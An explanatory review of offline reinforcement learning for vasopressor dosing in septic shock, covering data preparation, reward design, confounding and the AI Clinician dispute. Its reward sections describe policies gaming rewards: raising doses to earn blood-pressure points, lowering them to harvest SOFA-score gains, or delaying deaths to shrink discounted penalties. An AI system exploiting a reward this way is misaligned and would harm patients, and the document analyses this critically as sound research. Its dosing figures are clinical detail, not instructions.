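# Offline reinforcement learning for vasopressor dosing in intensive care: discrete and continuous doses and their safety

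## Vasopressors in intensive care and learning from past treatment

Vasopressors are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, mostly by narrowing blood vessels. Intensive care staff infuse them continuously through a pump and change the rate many times during a patient's stay, largely by judgement. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to derive better rules for these changes from the records of past patients. They use offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records to learn a rule for making a sequence of choices, without trying anything new on patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the uses of reinforcement learning in intensive care published from 2010 to 2019 and found 21 papers, 16 of them about drug dosing.

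### Septic shock and the harms of a wrong dose

Most of this work concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. Sepsis accounts for about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the current international guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails. *Early biomarkers for predicting sepsis-induced shock* gives the usual working definition. The patient needs a vasopressor, despite adequate fluids, to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg or more, and blood lactate stays above 2 mmol/L. Lactate builds up when cells are under metabolic stress.

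In septic shock, blood pressure falls because blood vessels widen and stop responding normally to the signals that would tighten them. Doctors give fluid first, but only about half of patients respond to it, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026). Norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, acts mainly on α1 receptors in the vessel walls. It tightens the arteries, which raises pressure directly, and the veins, which sends more blood back to the heart. It also acts more weakly on β1 receptors, which makes the heart contract harder. Vasopressin, the common second drug, is a hormone that the body runs short of in septic shock. It narrows vessels through a different receptor, V1a, so it can help when norepinephrine alone is losing its effect.

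Too little vasopressor leaves organs short of blood. The brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady over a range of pressures, but below a MAP of roughly 60 mmHg, flow falls linearly with pressure, as Prescott and colleagues explain. Time spent under 65 mmHg is associated with acute kidney injury. *Dynamic Arterial Elastance to Predict Mean Arterial Pressure Decrease* cites this risk as a reason not to lower norepinephrine too early.

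Too much of the drug can also starve tissue of blood, because vessels that narrow far enough cut off the flow. This ischaemia (injury from lack of blood) typically affects the fingers, toes, gut and heart muscle. In the fingers it can lead to amputation, as Jesani, Elkattawy and colleagues (2021) warn in *Vasopressor-Induced Digital Ischemia*, which reports a patient whose fingers died on both hands. Norepinephrine also disturbs the heart's rhythm. Hiroto and colleagues cite an observational study of 250 patients with septic shock in which 34% developed an abnormal rhythm, and both the highest dose and the length of the infusion independently predicted it. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) found digital ischaemia in 7.7% and new atrial fibrillation in 23.9% of 155 patients at one hospital, though septic shock alone can cause both.

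That last caveat matters when learning from treatment records. Hiroto and colleagues also cite a study in which only 17% of patients who needed the equivalent of 1.0 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or more survived. Clinicians give such doses to patients who are already dying, and Hiroto and colleagues caution that a high dose may simply mark very severe shock rather than cause death. Every method in this field has to separate the effect of a dose from the clinician's reasons for choosing it.

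### Starting, adjusting and stopping the infusion

Clinicians usually express the norepinephrine dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). For an 80 kg patient, 0.1 µg/kg/min is 8 µg/min. The prescribing information for Pfizer's norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP, gives a starting rate of 8 to 12 µg/min regardless of weight, which is 0.1 to 0.15 µg/kg/min for this patient but 0.16 to 0.24 µg/kg/min for a 50 kg patient. At the label's standard dilution of 4 µg/mL, 8 µg/min requires a pump rate of 120 mL/h.

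No universal starting dose exists. Many trials begin at 0.05 to 0.1 µg/kg/min. Hiroto and colleagues argue for 0.1 or more in selected patients because, in their analysis of a large intensive care database, lower starting doses often seemed too weak to bring severely low blood pressure up to target within an hour. After starting the infusion, clinicians repeatedly measure blood pressure and adjust the dose. Pfizer's label calls for readings every two minutes until the pressure reaches its target, then every five minutes for as long as the infusion runs. Pressure responds less as the dose rises, and in one observational study the response was markedly weaker from about 0.3 µg/kg/min upwards. An extra 0.05 µg/kg/min therefore raises pressure less in a patient already on 0.4 than in one on 0.1, but it still adds to the exposure that causes harm.

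When pressure stays above target, staff wean the patient by lowering the dose bit by bit until they can stop; the label warns against abrupt withdrawal. *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock* (Suganuma, Uchino and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese unit where nurses typically turned the pump down by 0.1 mL per hour when MAP exceeded 70 mmHg. Depending on the concentration in the syringe, that reduced the norepinephrine dose by 0.03 to 0.12 mg per hour, or about 0.006 to 0.025 µg/kg/min for a patient of 80 kg. Pressure still fell again within a day, far enough to need treatment, in 19% of patients who came off vasopressin first and 26% of those who came off norepinephrine first. This difference nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

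Vasopressin needs much less adjustment than norepinephrine. Most trials have used a fixed 0.03 units per minute, and the risk of ischaemia seems to rise above 0.04. In *Association Between Vasopressor Discontinuation Sequence and Clinical Outcomes in Septic Shock*, an analysis of a large database of intensive care records, 86 of the 87 patients who stayed on vasopressin after norepinephrine stopped were receiving about 0.04 units per minute or less. Clinicians mostly decide whether and when to start vasopressin, whereas they repeatedly decide how much norepinephrine to give, so the choice of how to represent a dose matters mainly for norepinephrine.

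### What the 2026 guidelines settle

For adults with septic shock, the guideline panel recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg over higher targets. Because clinicians cannot hold MAP at exactly 65 mmHg, the panel considers a range of about 5 mmHg either side reasonable. For patients aged 65 or older, it makes a new, weaker recommendation of 60 to 65 mmHg.

The evidence against aiming for a higher MAP is fairly good. One trial compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg and found no difference in deaths, but more atrial fibrillation with the higher target. OPTPRESS, a later Japanese trial, compared the same ranges in patients aged 65 and over. *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* reports that 39.3% of patients died within 90 days with the higher target and 28.6% with the lower, but notes that the trial stopped early, which tends to exaggerate an effect. A third trial, in 2,463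 older patients, compared permissive hypotension (60–65 mmHg) with usual care. Mortality was similar (41.0% and 43.8%), and the permissive group received less vasopressor. Under usual care, MAP averaged 73 mmHg. Clinicians in practice keep MAP well above 65, and their records contain the doses they use to do so.

The panel puts norepinephrine first, suggests adding vasopressin for patients "on escalating doses" of it, and suggests epinephrine if pressure remains inadequate on both. Neither the full text nor the list of recommendations in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* gives a norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin, although Hiroto and colleagues describe 0.25 to 0.50 µg/kg/min as the current recommendation. Panel members who use vasopressin reported starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with the middle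 half of them between 0.2 and 0.5. Research protocols vary even more. *High blood pressure-targeted management associated with reduced benefits of higher body mass* reports that OPTPRESS called for vasopressin from a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min, while the centres in *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock* were advised to wait until the dose exceeded 0.25.

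The recommendations on vasopressors also contain no starting rate for norepinephrine, no step size and no weaning schedule. Prescott and colleagues call for further studies of vasopressor selection and titration. The guidelines therefore specify the target pressure and the order of the drugs, but leave the hour-by-hour dose to the bedside clinician. A learned dosing rule would fill this gap, and past records are useful for learning one because clinicians dose differently, which allows their choices to be compared.

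### One dosing decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

At ten in the morning, the 80 kg patient has a MAP of 58 mmHg and a lactate of 3 mmol/L, and is receiving norepinephrine at 0.1 µg/kg/min. Someone has to set the norepinephrine rate for the next hour.

Reinforcement learning breaks this into a few parts, which Liu and colleagues map onto intensive care. The state is the patient's condition as the computer receives it, including vital signs, laboratory results, age, other illnesses and perhaps the current dose. The action is the treatment, in this case the norepinephrine rate until eleven. The action space is the set of available doses or dose changes. At eleven the patient is in a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance, and another decision is due.

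The reward is a number that scores what happened. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for example, it is +1 at the end of the record if the patient survived, −1 if not, and 0 at every earlier step. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a dose, or to probabilities over doses. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can account for more details of the individual patient. The recorded doses also follow a policy, called the clinician policy, although nobody wrote it down.

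Because the reward may arrive days after the decision, the method needs a way to credit a dose at ten o'clock for what follows. It adds up future rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a reward three days away counts for a little under half of its face value. The expected total after giving dose *a* in state *s* is the Q-value of that dose in that state. If every later decision is the best one available, the Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

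$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here *r* is the reward over the next hour, *s′* is the state an hour later, *a′* is any dose allowed then, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible outcomes of that hour. The value of a dose now is the reward it brings in the next hour plus the discounted value of the best dose in the state the patient reaches.

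As an invented example, suppose that raising the rate to 0.15 µg/kg/min gives an 80% chance of a MAP above 65 by eleven, and that leaving it at 0.1 gives a 40% chance. Suppose also that the best available Q-value at eleven is 0.7 if the pressure has recovered and 0.3 if it has not, and that no reward arrives during the hour. The Q-value of raising the dose is then 0.99 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.61, and that of leaving it alone is 0.99 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.46. A policy that chooses the action with the higher Q-value therefore raises the dose. In practice, the true probabilities and Q-values are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them, typically by starting from rough guesses and applying the equation repeatedly to recorded hours until its two sides agree.

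### Learning without trying the doses

An algorithm can learn a board game by trying moves, since losing uses up only computing time. Trying untested doses of norepinephrine on patients could cause kidney failure or turn their fingers black, so work on vasopressor dosing has relied on stored records instead. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an early paper on dosing fluids and vasopressors, notes that the data limit what the algorithm can explore, which makes the truly optimal policy hard to learn.

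How hard it is to estimate a dose's effect from the records depends on the dose. Two days later, the same patient has a MAP of 85 mmHg, a normal lactate and norepinephrine down to 0.05 µg/kg/min. In this state, clinicians lower the dose or stop the drug, and almost none would give 0.5 µg/kg/min, which is 40 µg/min for this patient. The support of the data in a state is the set of doses that clinicians gave often enough in similar states to allow an estimate from the records. Here, 0.02 µg/kg/min is within the support, while 0.5 µg/kg/min is far outside it.

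The algorithm will still produce a Q-value for a dose of 0.5, because a fitted model returns a number for any input. Suppose the records contain 5,000 hours similar to this one. In three of them the charted dose is 0.5, perhaps because of a typing error, and all three patients lived. The model might then estimate a Q-value of 0.9 for the 0.5 dose, when the true value is far lower, and correctly estimate 0.8 for the 0.02 dose. An extrapolation error is a wrong Q-value like the first one, for a dose that is rare or absent in the records for that state.

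Errors of this kind are rare but do disproportionate damage, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over all allowed doses and so selects estimates that are too high. Estimates that are too low mostly go unused. The policy now chooses 0.5 over 0.02 for a patient who needs hardly any drug. The inflated 0.9 also enters the value of every earlier state that can lead to this one, including the decision at ten o'clock two days before. If the algorithm could try the dose, the bad result would soon lower the estimate, but a fixed set of records allows no such correction. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which let its policy choose doses on a continuous scale, treats extrapolation error as the main difficulty of offline learning. Much of the later work tries to limit this error by keeping the policy close to what clinicians have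 done.

An infusion pump accepts almost any rate, so the designer must decide which rates the policy may choose. This decision affects how many unsupported doses the maximum over estimated values can reach, what errors the policy makes, and how well anyone can detect them.

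## Turning infusion records into states, doses and rewards

Hospital databases contain time-stamped pump rates, blood pressures and laboratory results. Researchers have to construct states, actions and rewards from these records, and their choices can change what a dose appears to do before any algorithm has run.

### Choosing the patients

Studies in this area often use two American databases. MIMIC-IV covers more than 60,000 intensive care patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, reports that the eICU database covers over 200,000 admissions to more than 200 institutions in 2014 and 2015.

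The same database can yield very different cohorts. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) and *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) both use MIMIC-IV, the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and a window from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after. Tan and colleagues kept stays of 12 hours to 21 days that had a discharge summary, leaving 25,370. Xu and colleagues' exclusions, which included stays under 24 hours and patients with more than 60% of their data missing, left 7,501. Requiring a minimum stay removes anyone who died sooner, probably including many patients on very high doses, so the remaining records make those doses look safer than they were.

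### Cutting time into steps

Nurses adjust infusion pumps when the patient needs it, but most algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, 10 of which used only four-hour steps. The convention goes back to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for dosing fluids and vasopressors.

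A patient in shock can need several dose changes within four hours. In an invented example, a patient on norepinephrine at 0.05 µg/kg/min has a MAP that averages 70 mmHg from eight until noon, then 52 over the next hour. At one o'clock the nurse raises the rate to 0.30, and MAP recovers to 66. At two the nurse cuts the rate to 0.10, and MAP averages 72 and then 70 over the next two hours. A researcher has to turn the hourly rates from noon to four (0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10) into one action. The last column below uses the dose levels of Sun and Tang, where level 2 runs from 0.08 to 0.20 and level 3 from 0.20 to 0.45.

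| Coding of the window | Recorded dose (µg/kg/min) | Change from 0.05 | Dose level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.30 | +0.25 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.1375 | +0.0875 | 2 |
| Last value | 0.10 | +0.05 | 2 |

The same care becomes three different actions on a continuous scale or as steps from the previous dose, and two with these bins. Only the mean preserves the amount of drug given. Sun and Tang used the maximum, as the AI Clinician's successors often do. If a policy trained this way recommends 0.30 and a nurse runs the pump at 0.30 for four hours, the patient receives more than twice as much drug as the patient in the record did.

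The researcher also has to decide which state to pair with each action. Taking both from the same window is a mistake, because the state then includes measurements from after the dose, which no policy at the bedside could have. MAP from noon to four averages 65, so the record would show a patient exactly at target who received 0.30, even though the 0.30 partly produced that 65. The algorithm would then learn to respond to pressures that the treatment has already corrected. Sun and Tang, of Emory University, avoid this look-ahead bias by building the state from one window and taking the action from the next, an alignment they credit to a 2025 paper by Tang and colleagues.

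The corrected alignment still has a different error. The state is now the morning's MAP of 70, the action is 0.30 and the next state is the afternoon's average of 65. The nurse raised the dose because the pressure had fallen, but the rise comes before the fall in the record, as if a sixfold increase in a vasopressor had lowered blood pressure. Coding the dose by its maximum makes this reversal most extreme, while coding it by its last value hides the rescue altogether.

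### A simulated trial of resampling

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied how often this happens and how much harm it does. They used insulin, which, like vasopressors, is infused continuously in intensive care and adjusted against a measured target. In the records of 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients, they looked for high glucose followed by an increase in insulin, or low glucose followed by a decrease. In more than 70% of these pairs, both events fell in the same window, so preparing the data reversed their order. The share was already high with one-hour windows and grew as the windows widened, because staff react quickly. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart, starting at a random time, fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time. Staff adjusting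 norepinephrine check blood pressure every few minutes, so reversals are probably at least as common with that drug.

Frost and colleagues ran their trial in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They split 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A competent but imperfect computer policy stood in for the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, and generated 10 million recorded steps. The researchers prepared four versions of these records: one unchanged, one treated as a new decision every 10 minutes, one averaged over two hours and one averaged over four hours. They trained three algorithms 50 times on each version and then tested the resulting policies on the test patients.

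Policies trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician whose records they had learned from, whichever algorithm was used, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. Two-hour data gave better results than four-hour data, but still no improvement on the clinician. Standard retrospective evaluation on the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because it used the same distorted data as the training. These policies chose insulin rates on a continuous scale, so continuous dosing did not make up for the coarse time steps.

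The effect may differ in size for vasopressors, because the simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas a real one acts sooner when a patient deteriorates. The simulator also recorded far fewer variables than an intensive care unit does. However, the reversal in the real insulin records does not depend on the simulator.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times of decisions and adjusting the Bellman equation to suit. If the clinician holds dose *a* for a time Δt before the next decision, then

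$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

where *r* now collects all the rewards during the interval and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the state at its end. With γ = 0.99 per hour, the equation multiplies the later value by 0.99 after one hour and by about 0.97 after three. Few researchers have done anything like this. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data and only one modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

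Shortening the step is the easier remedy, but the evidence for it in sepsis is thin. Sun and Tang trained policies on 18,377 stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and they favour one or two hours. But when they tested their more stable set of policies on four-hour data, the estimated values were 94.87, 94.87, 94.92 and 94.37 out of 100, against 94.09 for clinicians. Every confidence interval spanned about four points. These are also retrospective estimates from resampled data, and estimates of this kind failed in the insulin trial.

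### Filling the gaps

Staff may measure lactate only a few times a day, so most hourly or four-hourly states lack a fresh value. Researchers usually carry the last one forward. If a patient's lactate was 1.8 mmol/L at six in the morning, the state at two in the afternoon still contains 1.8, though the true value may have doubled. Tan and colleagues add the time since each measurement to the state, so an algorithm can learn to give old values less weight. Xu and colleagues use the same information in the reward, so a normal reading adds less to the reward when it is old.

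A gap in the infusion record does more direct damage, because a missing dose looks like a low one. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, warn that this shifts the estimated value of every action. The size of the shift depends on how the data are extracted. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a 2026 study of early recovery from shock, assigns a length of one minute to any MIMIC-IV infusion that has no end time. Under that rule, six hours of norepinephrine at 0.2 µg/kg/min with a missing end time would average about 0.0006 µg/kg/min over those six hours, and the patient would appear to have come through shock on almost no norepinephrine.

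### Putting several drugs on one scale

Many patients receive more than one vasopressor. To get a single number, researchers convert each drug to the dose of norepinephrine that would raise pressure by the same amount. The version that Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *An updated “norepinephrine equivalent” score in intensive care*, proposed is now common. For the five main drugs it is

$$\text{NEE} = \text{norepinephrine} + \text{epinephrine} + 0.01 \times \text{dopamine} + 0.06 \times \text{phenylephrine} + 2.5 \times \text{vasopressin}$$

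with vasopressin in units per minute and the rest in µg/kg/min. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* (2026) writes out the full formula, which has factors for six rarer drugs as well.

The evidence for the conversion factors is uneven. For dopamine, two randomised trials put the ratio to norepinephrine at about 80 and 140, and the largest trial supported 100. The factor for phenylephrine rests on a small non-randomised study in septic shock and a trial in patients under spinal anaesthesia. A table in the paper's later *Correction* shows that older formulas differ a good deal. For a patient on norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min, phenylephrine at 1.0 µg/kg/min and vasopressin at 0.04 units per minute, the 2023 formula gives 0.26 µg/kg/min, one from a 2017 trial gives 0.30, and one from 2013 gives 0.75. Sun and Tang's bins would group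 0.26 with 0.30 but separate them from 0.75. A continuous action space would treat all three as different doses.

Some countries label norepinephrine by the weight of the salt and others by the weight of the active base, so the same infusion has twice the number in salt as in base. The letter *Norepinephrine formulation for equivalent vasopressive score* cites an international survey in which half of 820 respondents did not know which formulation their own unit used. The error may be constant and harmless within one hospital's records, but it matters when a policy learned in one country is used to recommend doses in another that labels the drug differently.

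The conversion also discards information that a dosing policy needs. It equates drugs by their effect on pressure, which is a poor guide to their effects on fingers, gut or heart rhythm. Because staff usually run vasopressin at a fixed rate, starting it at 0.04 units per minute adds 0.10 to the recorded dose at once. If a nurse starts vasopressin at that rate and lowers norepinephrine from 0.30 to 0.25, the recorded dose rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

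### Clipping extreme doses

Researchers often clip charted rates, replacing any value above a ceiling with the ceiling, because some are impossible or nearly so. Suppose a nurse types 5.0 instead of 0.5. The error may not matter if doses are binned, since both numbers fall in an open-ended top level such as Sun and Tang's, which starts at 0.45. But if doses are continuous, the 5.0 stretches the dose scale and makes extrapolation errors more likely in a range where there are almost no patients. Clipping the value to 1.0 reduces both the stretching and the risk of extrapolation error.

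However, a ceiling of 1.0 records a true dose of 2.0 as 1.0, so the outcomes of the sickest patients count against a dose they did not receive. An open-ended top level starting at 0.45 causes the same problem for higher doses, and a recommendation of "0.45 or more" doesn't specify a dose for the clinician to give. No ceiling can catch an error within the normal range, such as 0.5 entered for 0.05. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes a check that can. It calculates how much the estimated value of a policy would change if each record were removed on its own, and shows clinicians the few records that matter most, so they have a chance to notice if the case for a policy depends on one implausible hour.

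### Scoring what happened

The simplest reward is survival, which Xu and colleagues score in their baseline as +100 for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there. A patient who survives but loses several fingers because of the dose still counts as +100. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later deaths. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a death after 24 hours counts as −78.6 from the start of treatment, and a death after 72 hours as −48.5. A policy can therefore improve its score with heavy doses that delay a death without making recovery more likely.

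Rewards based on blood pressure give faster feedback but are easier to exploit. Xu and colleagues give the example of a reward of +1 whenever MAP is between 70 and 80 mmHg, which they expect to encourage whatever raises pressure most directly. A patient with a MAP of 66 mmHg on 0.30 µg/kg/min already meets the guideline target. Raising the dose to 0.45 µg/kg/min might bring MAP to 72 mmHg and earn a point every hour, with no penalty for the added risk of ischaemia and arrhythmia.

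Mixed rewards try to cover more of the patient's condition. A common one combines survival with lactate and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each. Tan and colleagues write it as

$$r_t = c_0 \tanh(n_t) + c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) + c_2 \tanh(L_{t+1} - L_t) + r_{\text{outcome}}$$

where *n* is the number of organ systems with any dysfunction, *L* is lactate, the constants penalise worse values, and the survival term applies only at the end. The function tanh flattens out quickly: it is 0.995 for three failing organs and 0.999 for four, so the first term barely registers the fourth. The second term has a stranger effect. In the original SOFA score, norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min counts as 4 points for the circulation, and 0.1 or less counts as 3. Turning the pump down from 0.12 to 0.10 therefore earns an immediate reward even if MAP slips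 to 60. Here the harmful dose is too low.

Two projects from 2026 use large language models to design the reward. Xu and colleagues have a model write a function Φ that measures how close the patient is to healthy values, then reward the change in it and subtract a cost for treatment:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

Because the reward follows changes in Φ, a policy cannot keep gaining reward by holding MAP at 75, and the last term penalizes drug use. If λ, the weight on that penalty, is too small, the reward permits overtreatment, and if it is too large, a policy can score higher by leaving a patient in shock. Policies trained on these rewards scored 60% to 77% higher than clinicians across three treatment tasks, but only in retrospective estimates.

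Tan and colleagues let a language model read discharge summaries and grade each patient's course from 1 (a rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). Its grades agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. A second model then learned a reward for each step such that better courses have higher totals. If *R* is the total for a course, the assumed probability that course *i* is better than course *j* is

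$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73%. The totals tracked days free of organ support better than a survival reward did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.38) and tracked mortality slightly worse.

One weakness of the learned reward is that it takes the dose as an input. Patients who did badly had received more vasopressor, so the model can learn that the drug itself is harmful. Tan and colleagues found that the reward consistently penalised higher doses in less sick patients. They consider this clinically plausible, and it may be, but the same pattern would appear if the drug were harmless and doctors gave more of it to patients who were getting worse.

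### Why high doses look deadly

Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 200 patients, 100 have severe shock and 100 have mild shock, and clinicians give a high dose to most of the severe group.

| | Died on high dose | Died on low dose |
|---|---|---|
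| Severe shock | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mild shock | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The high dose is better in both groups, yet overall mortality is twice as high among patients who received it. If severity is recorded, adjusting for it solves the problem. Averaging mortality across the two groups, weighted by size (equal here), gives 27.5% on the high dose and 35% on the low dose, correctly showing that the high dose is better.

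Now suppose that half of the severe patients look mild in the data, perhaps because their last lactate was hours old. With them included, mortality in the "mild" group becomes 35% on the high dose and 16% on the low. The data now show 50 severe and 150 mild patients, so the same adjustment gives a mortality of 39% on the high dose and 27% on the low, and the better dose looks worse again. A cohort a thousand times larger would not help, because the percentages would stay the same.

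The choice of state variables therefore matters a great deal. The 48 variables that Tan and colleagues use include MAP but not the current vasopressor dose. A patient with a MAP of 66 on a dose of 0.15 is in much less danger than one with the same MAP on 0.60, but the algorithm can distinguish them only through their other measurements. Stepwise dosing has the same problem, because clinicians increase the dose when patients deteriorate, which makes increases look harmful. The bias can also make low doses look harmful, because when a team stops treatment for a dying patient, the final hours show a dose of zero followed by death.

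Some causes of a dosing decision are not recorded in the database. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists control of the infection's source, antibiotic decisions and clinicians' judgement among the factors its data may not fully capture. The study trained its policy with a method that lowers the estimated value of doses with little support in the data, but it cautions that this cannot remove treatment-selection bias, residual confounding or measurement error. Even a high dose that is well supported by thousands of records may have the wrong Q-value.

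The E-value is the usual measure of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result completely. It is the smallest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that the factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome. *ABC’S of AI* illustrates it with OVISS, a reinforcement learning study of when to start vasopressin, in which following the learned rule was associated with lower odds of death (an odds ratio of 0.81). The E-value is 1.46, so a factor that made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive the recommended treatment and 1.46 times as likely to survive could account for the whole benefit. Associations that strong are plausible in intensive care, where prompt drainage of an abscess or a more experienced team on duty that night might produce them.

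## Representing the dose as bins or steps

Most rates an infusion pump accepts appear in the records too rarely for an algorithm to learn their effects, so researchers usually give the policy a short list of options. Some divide the dose range into bins with equal numbers of records (quantile bins) or equal widths, and the policy picks a bin. Others let the policy pick a fixed change from the current dose, such as 0.05 µg/kg/min up or down. These designs differ in which doses they treat as the same and in how far the dose can move in one decision.

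### The 25 actions of the AI Clinician

The best-known scheme uses quantile bins and appears in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, which Matthieu Komorowski co-wrote in 2017. The study took the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window. For each treatment, it assigned windows with no dose to level 0 and split the rest into four equal-sized levels. Combining the five fluid levels with the five vasopressor levels gives 25 actions. "Continuous" in the title refers only to the patient's state, which a neural network received as 47 measurements.

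A year later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They kept the grid but simplified the state. They developed the system on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

Komorowski and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the four-hour patient records, each with 48 variables, into 750 groups of similar records, and treated each group as a state. They then counted how often each action in each state led to each other state to build a table of transition probabilities. Surviving 90 days earned +100 and dying earned −100. With the probabilities and rewards in tables, a computer can solve the Bellman equation directly. It starts from a random policy, calculates the value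 of every state under that policy, switches each state to the action with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The researchers did this for 500 different groupings and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value.

The vasopressor levels were zero, 0.001–0.08, 0.08–0.22, 0.22–0.45 and above 0.45 µg/kg/min, in norepinephrine equivalents. The researchers used the median of the recorded doses in each level as the recommended dose.

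In the test units, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 56.9 for clinicians. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below them.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because confounding by indication could produce it. Patients who receive far more vasopressor than others in their group are probably sicker than the 48 variables show. The gap is also an average over each patient's stay, so an excess on one day can cancel a shortfall on the next.

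The data were also sparse. The 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 combinations, and the 13,666 admissions used for training averaged about 14 steps each, which makes roughly ten records per combination, very unevenly spread. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but chance can still make a dose look safe when only five patients received it. If one in five patients in a state dies whatever the treatment, all five will survive about a third of the time. Doubling the number of vasopressor levels would halve the average to about five records per combination.

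### The dispute over what it had learned

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the odd result that, in most of the original paper's 500 models, giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone had a higher estimated value than what clinicians did.

To investigate, they rebuilt the system with the same 25 actions but one-hour steps, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both treatments. Their best policy scored about 40, against 15 to 20 for clinicians. But for the one patient whose course they plotted, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period when MAP was often below 65 mmHg.

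Jeter and colleagues first blamed the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to patients whose clinicians disagreed with the policy, so a policy can go untested on the hardest cases. They also objected to the four-hour windows, which can hide a fall in blood pressure and the response to it. Finally, a reward based only on survival does not directly teach the algorithm how vasopressors affect MAP.

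The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), objected that testing a different model on a different cohort could reveal little about the original. It called the plotted patient cherry-picked and noted that the clinicians had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests they had a reason that was not recorded. The evaluation method scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

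Komorowski and colleagues answer the point about the single patient well in their reply. But in explaining the no-drug result, they accept that the method can favour a policy because of which patients it counts. They argue that this did not happen to their own policy, which recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This higher dosing makes a general bias towards untreated patients unlikely, but a policy could still score better if it is evaluated on the healthier patients at each dose.

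The reply also reports that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the policy recommended an action that clinicians had chosen at most 5% of the time.

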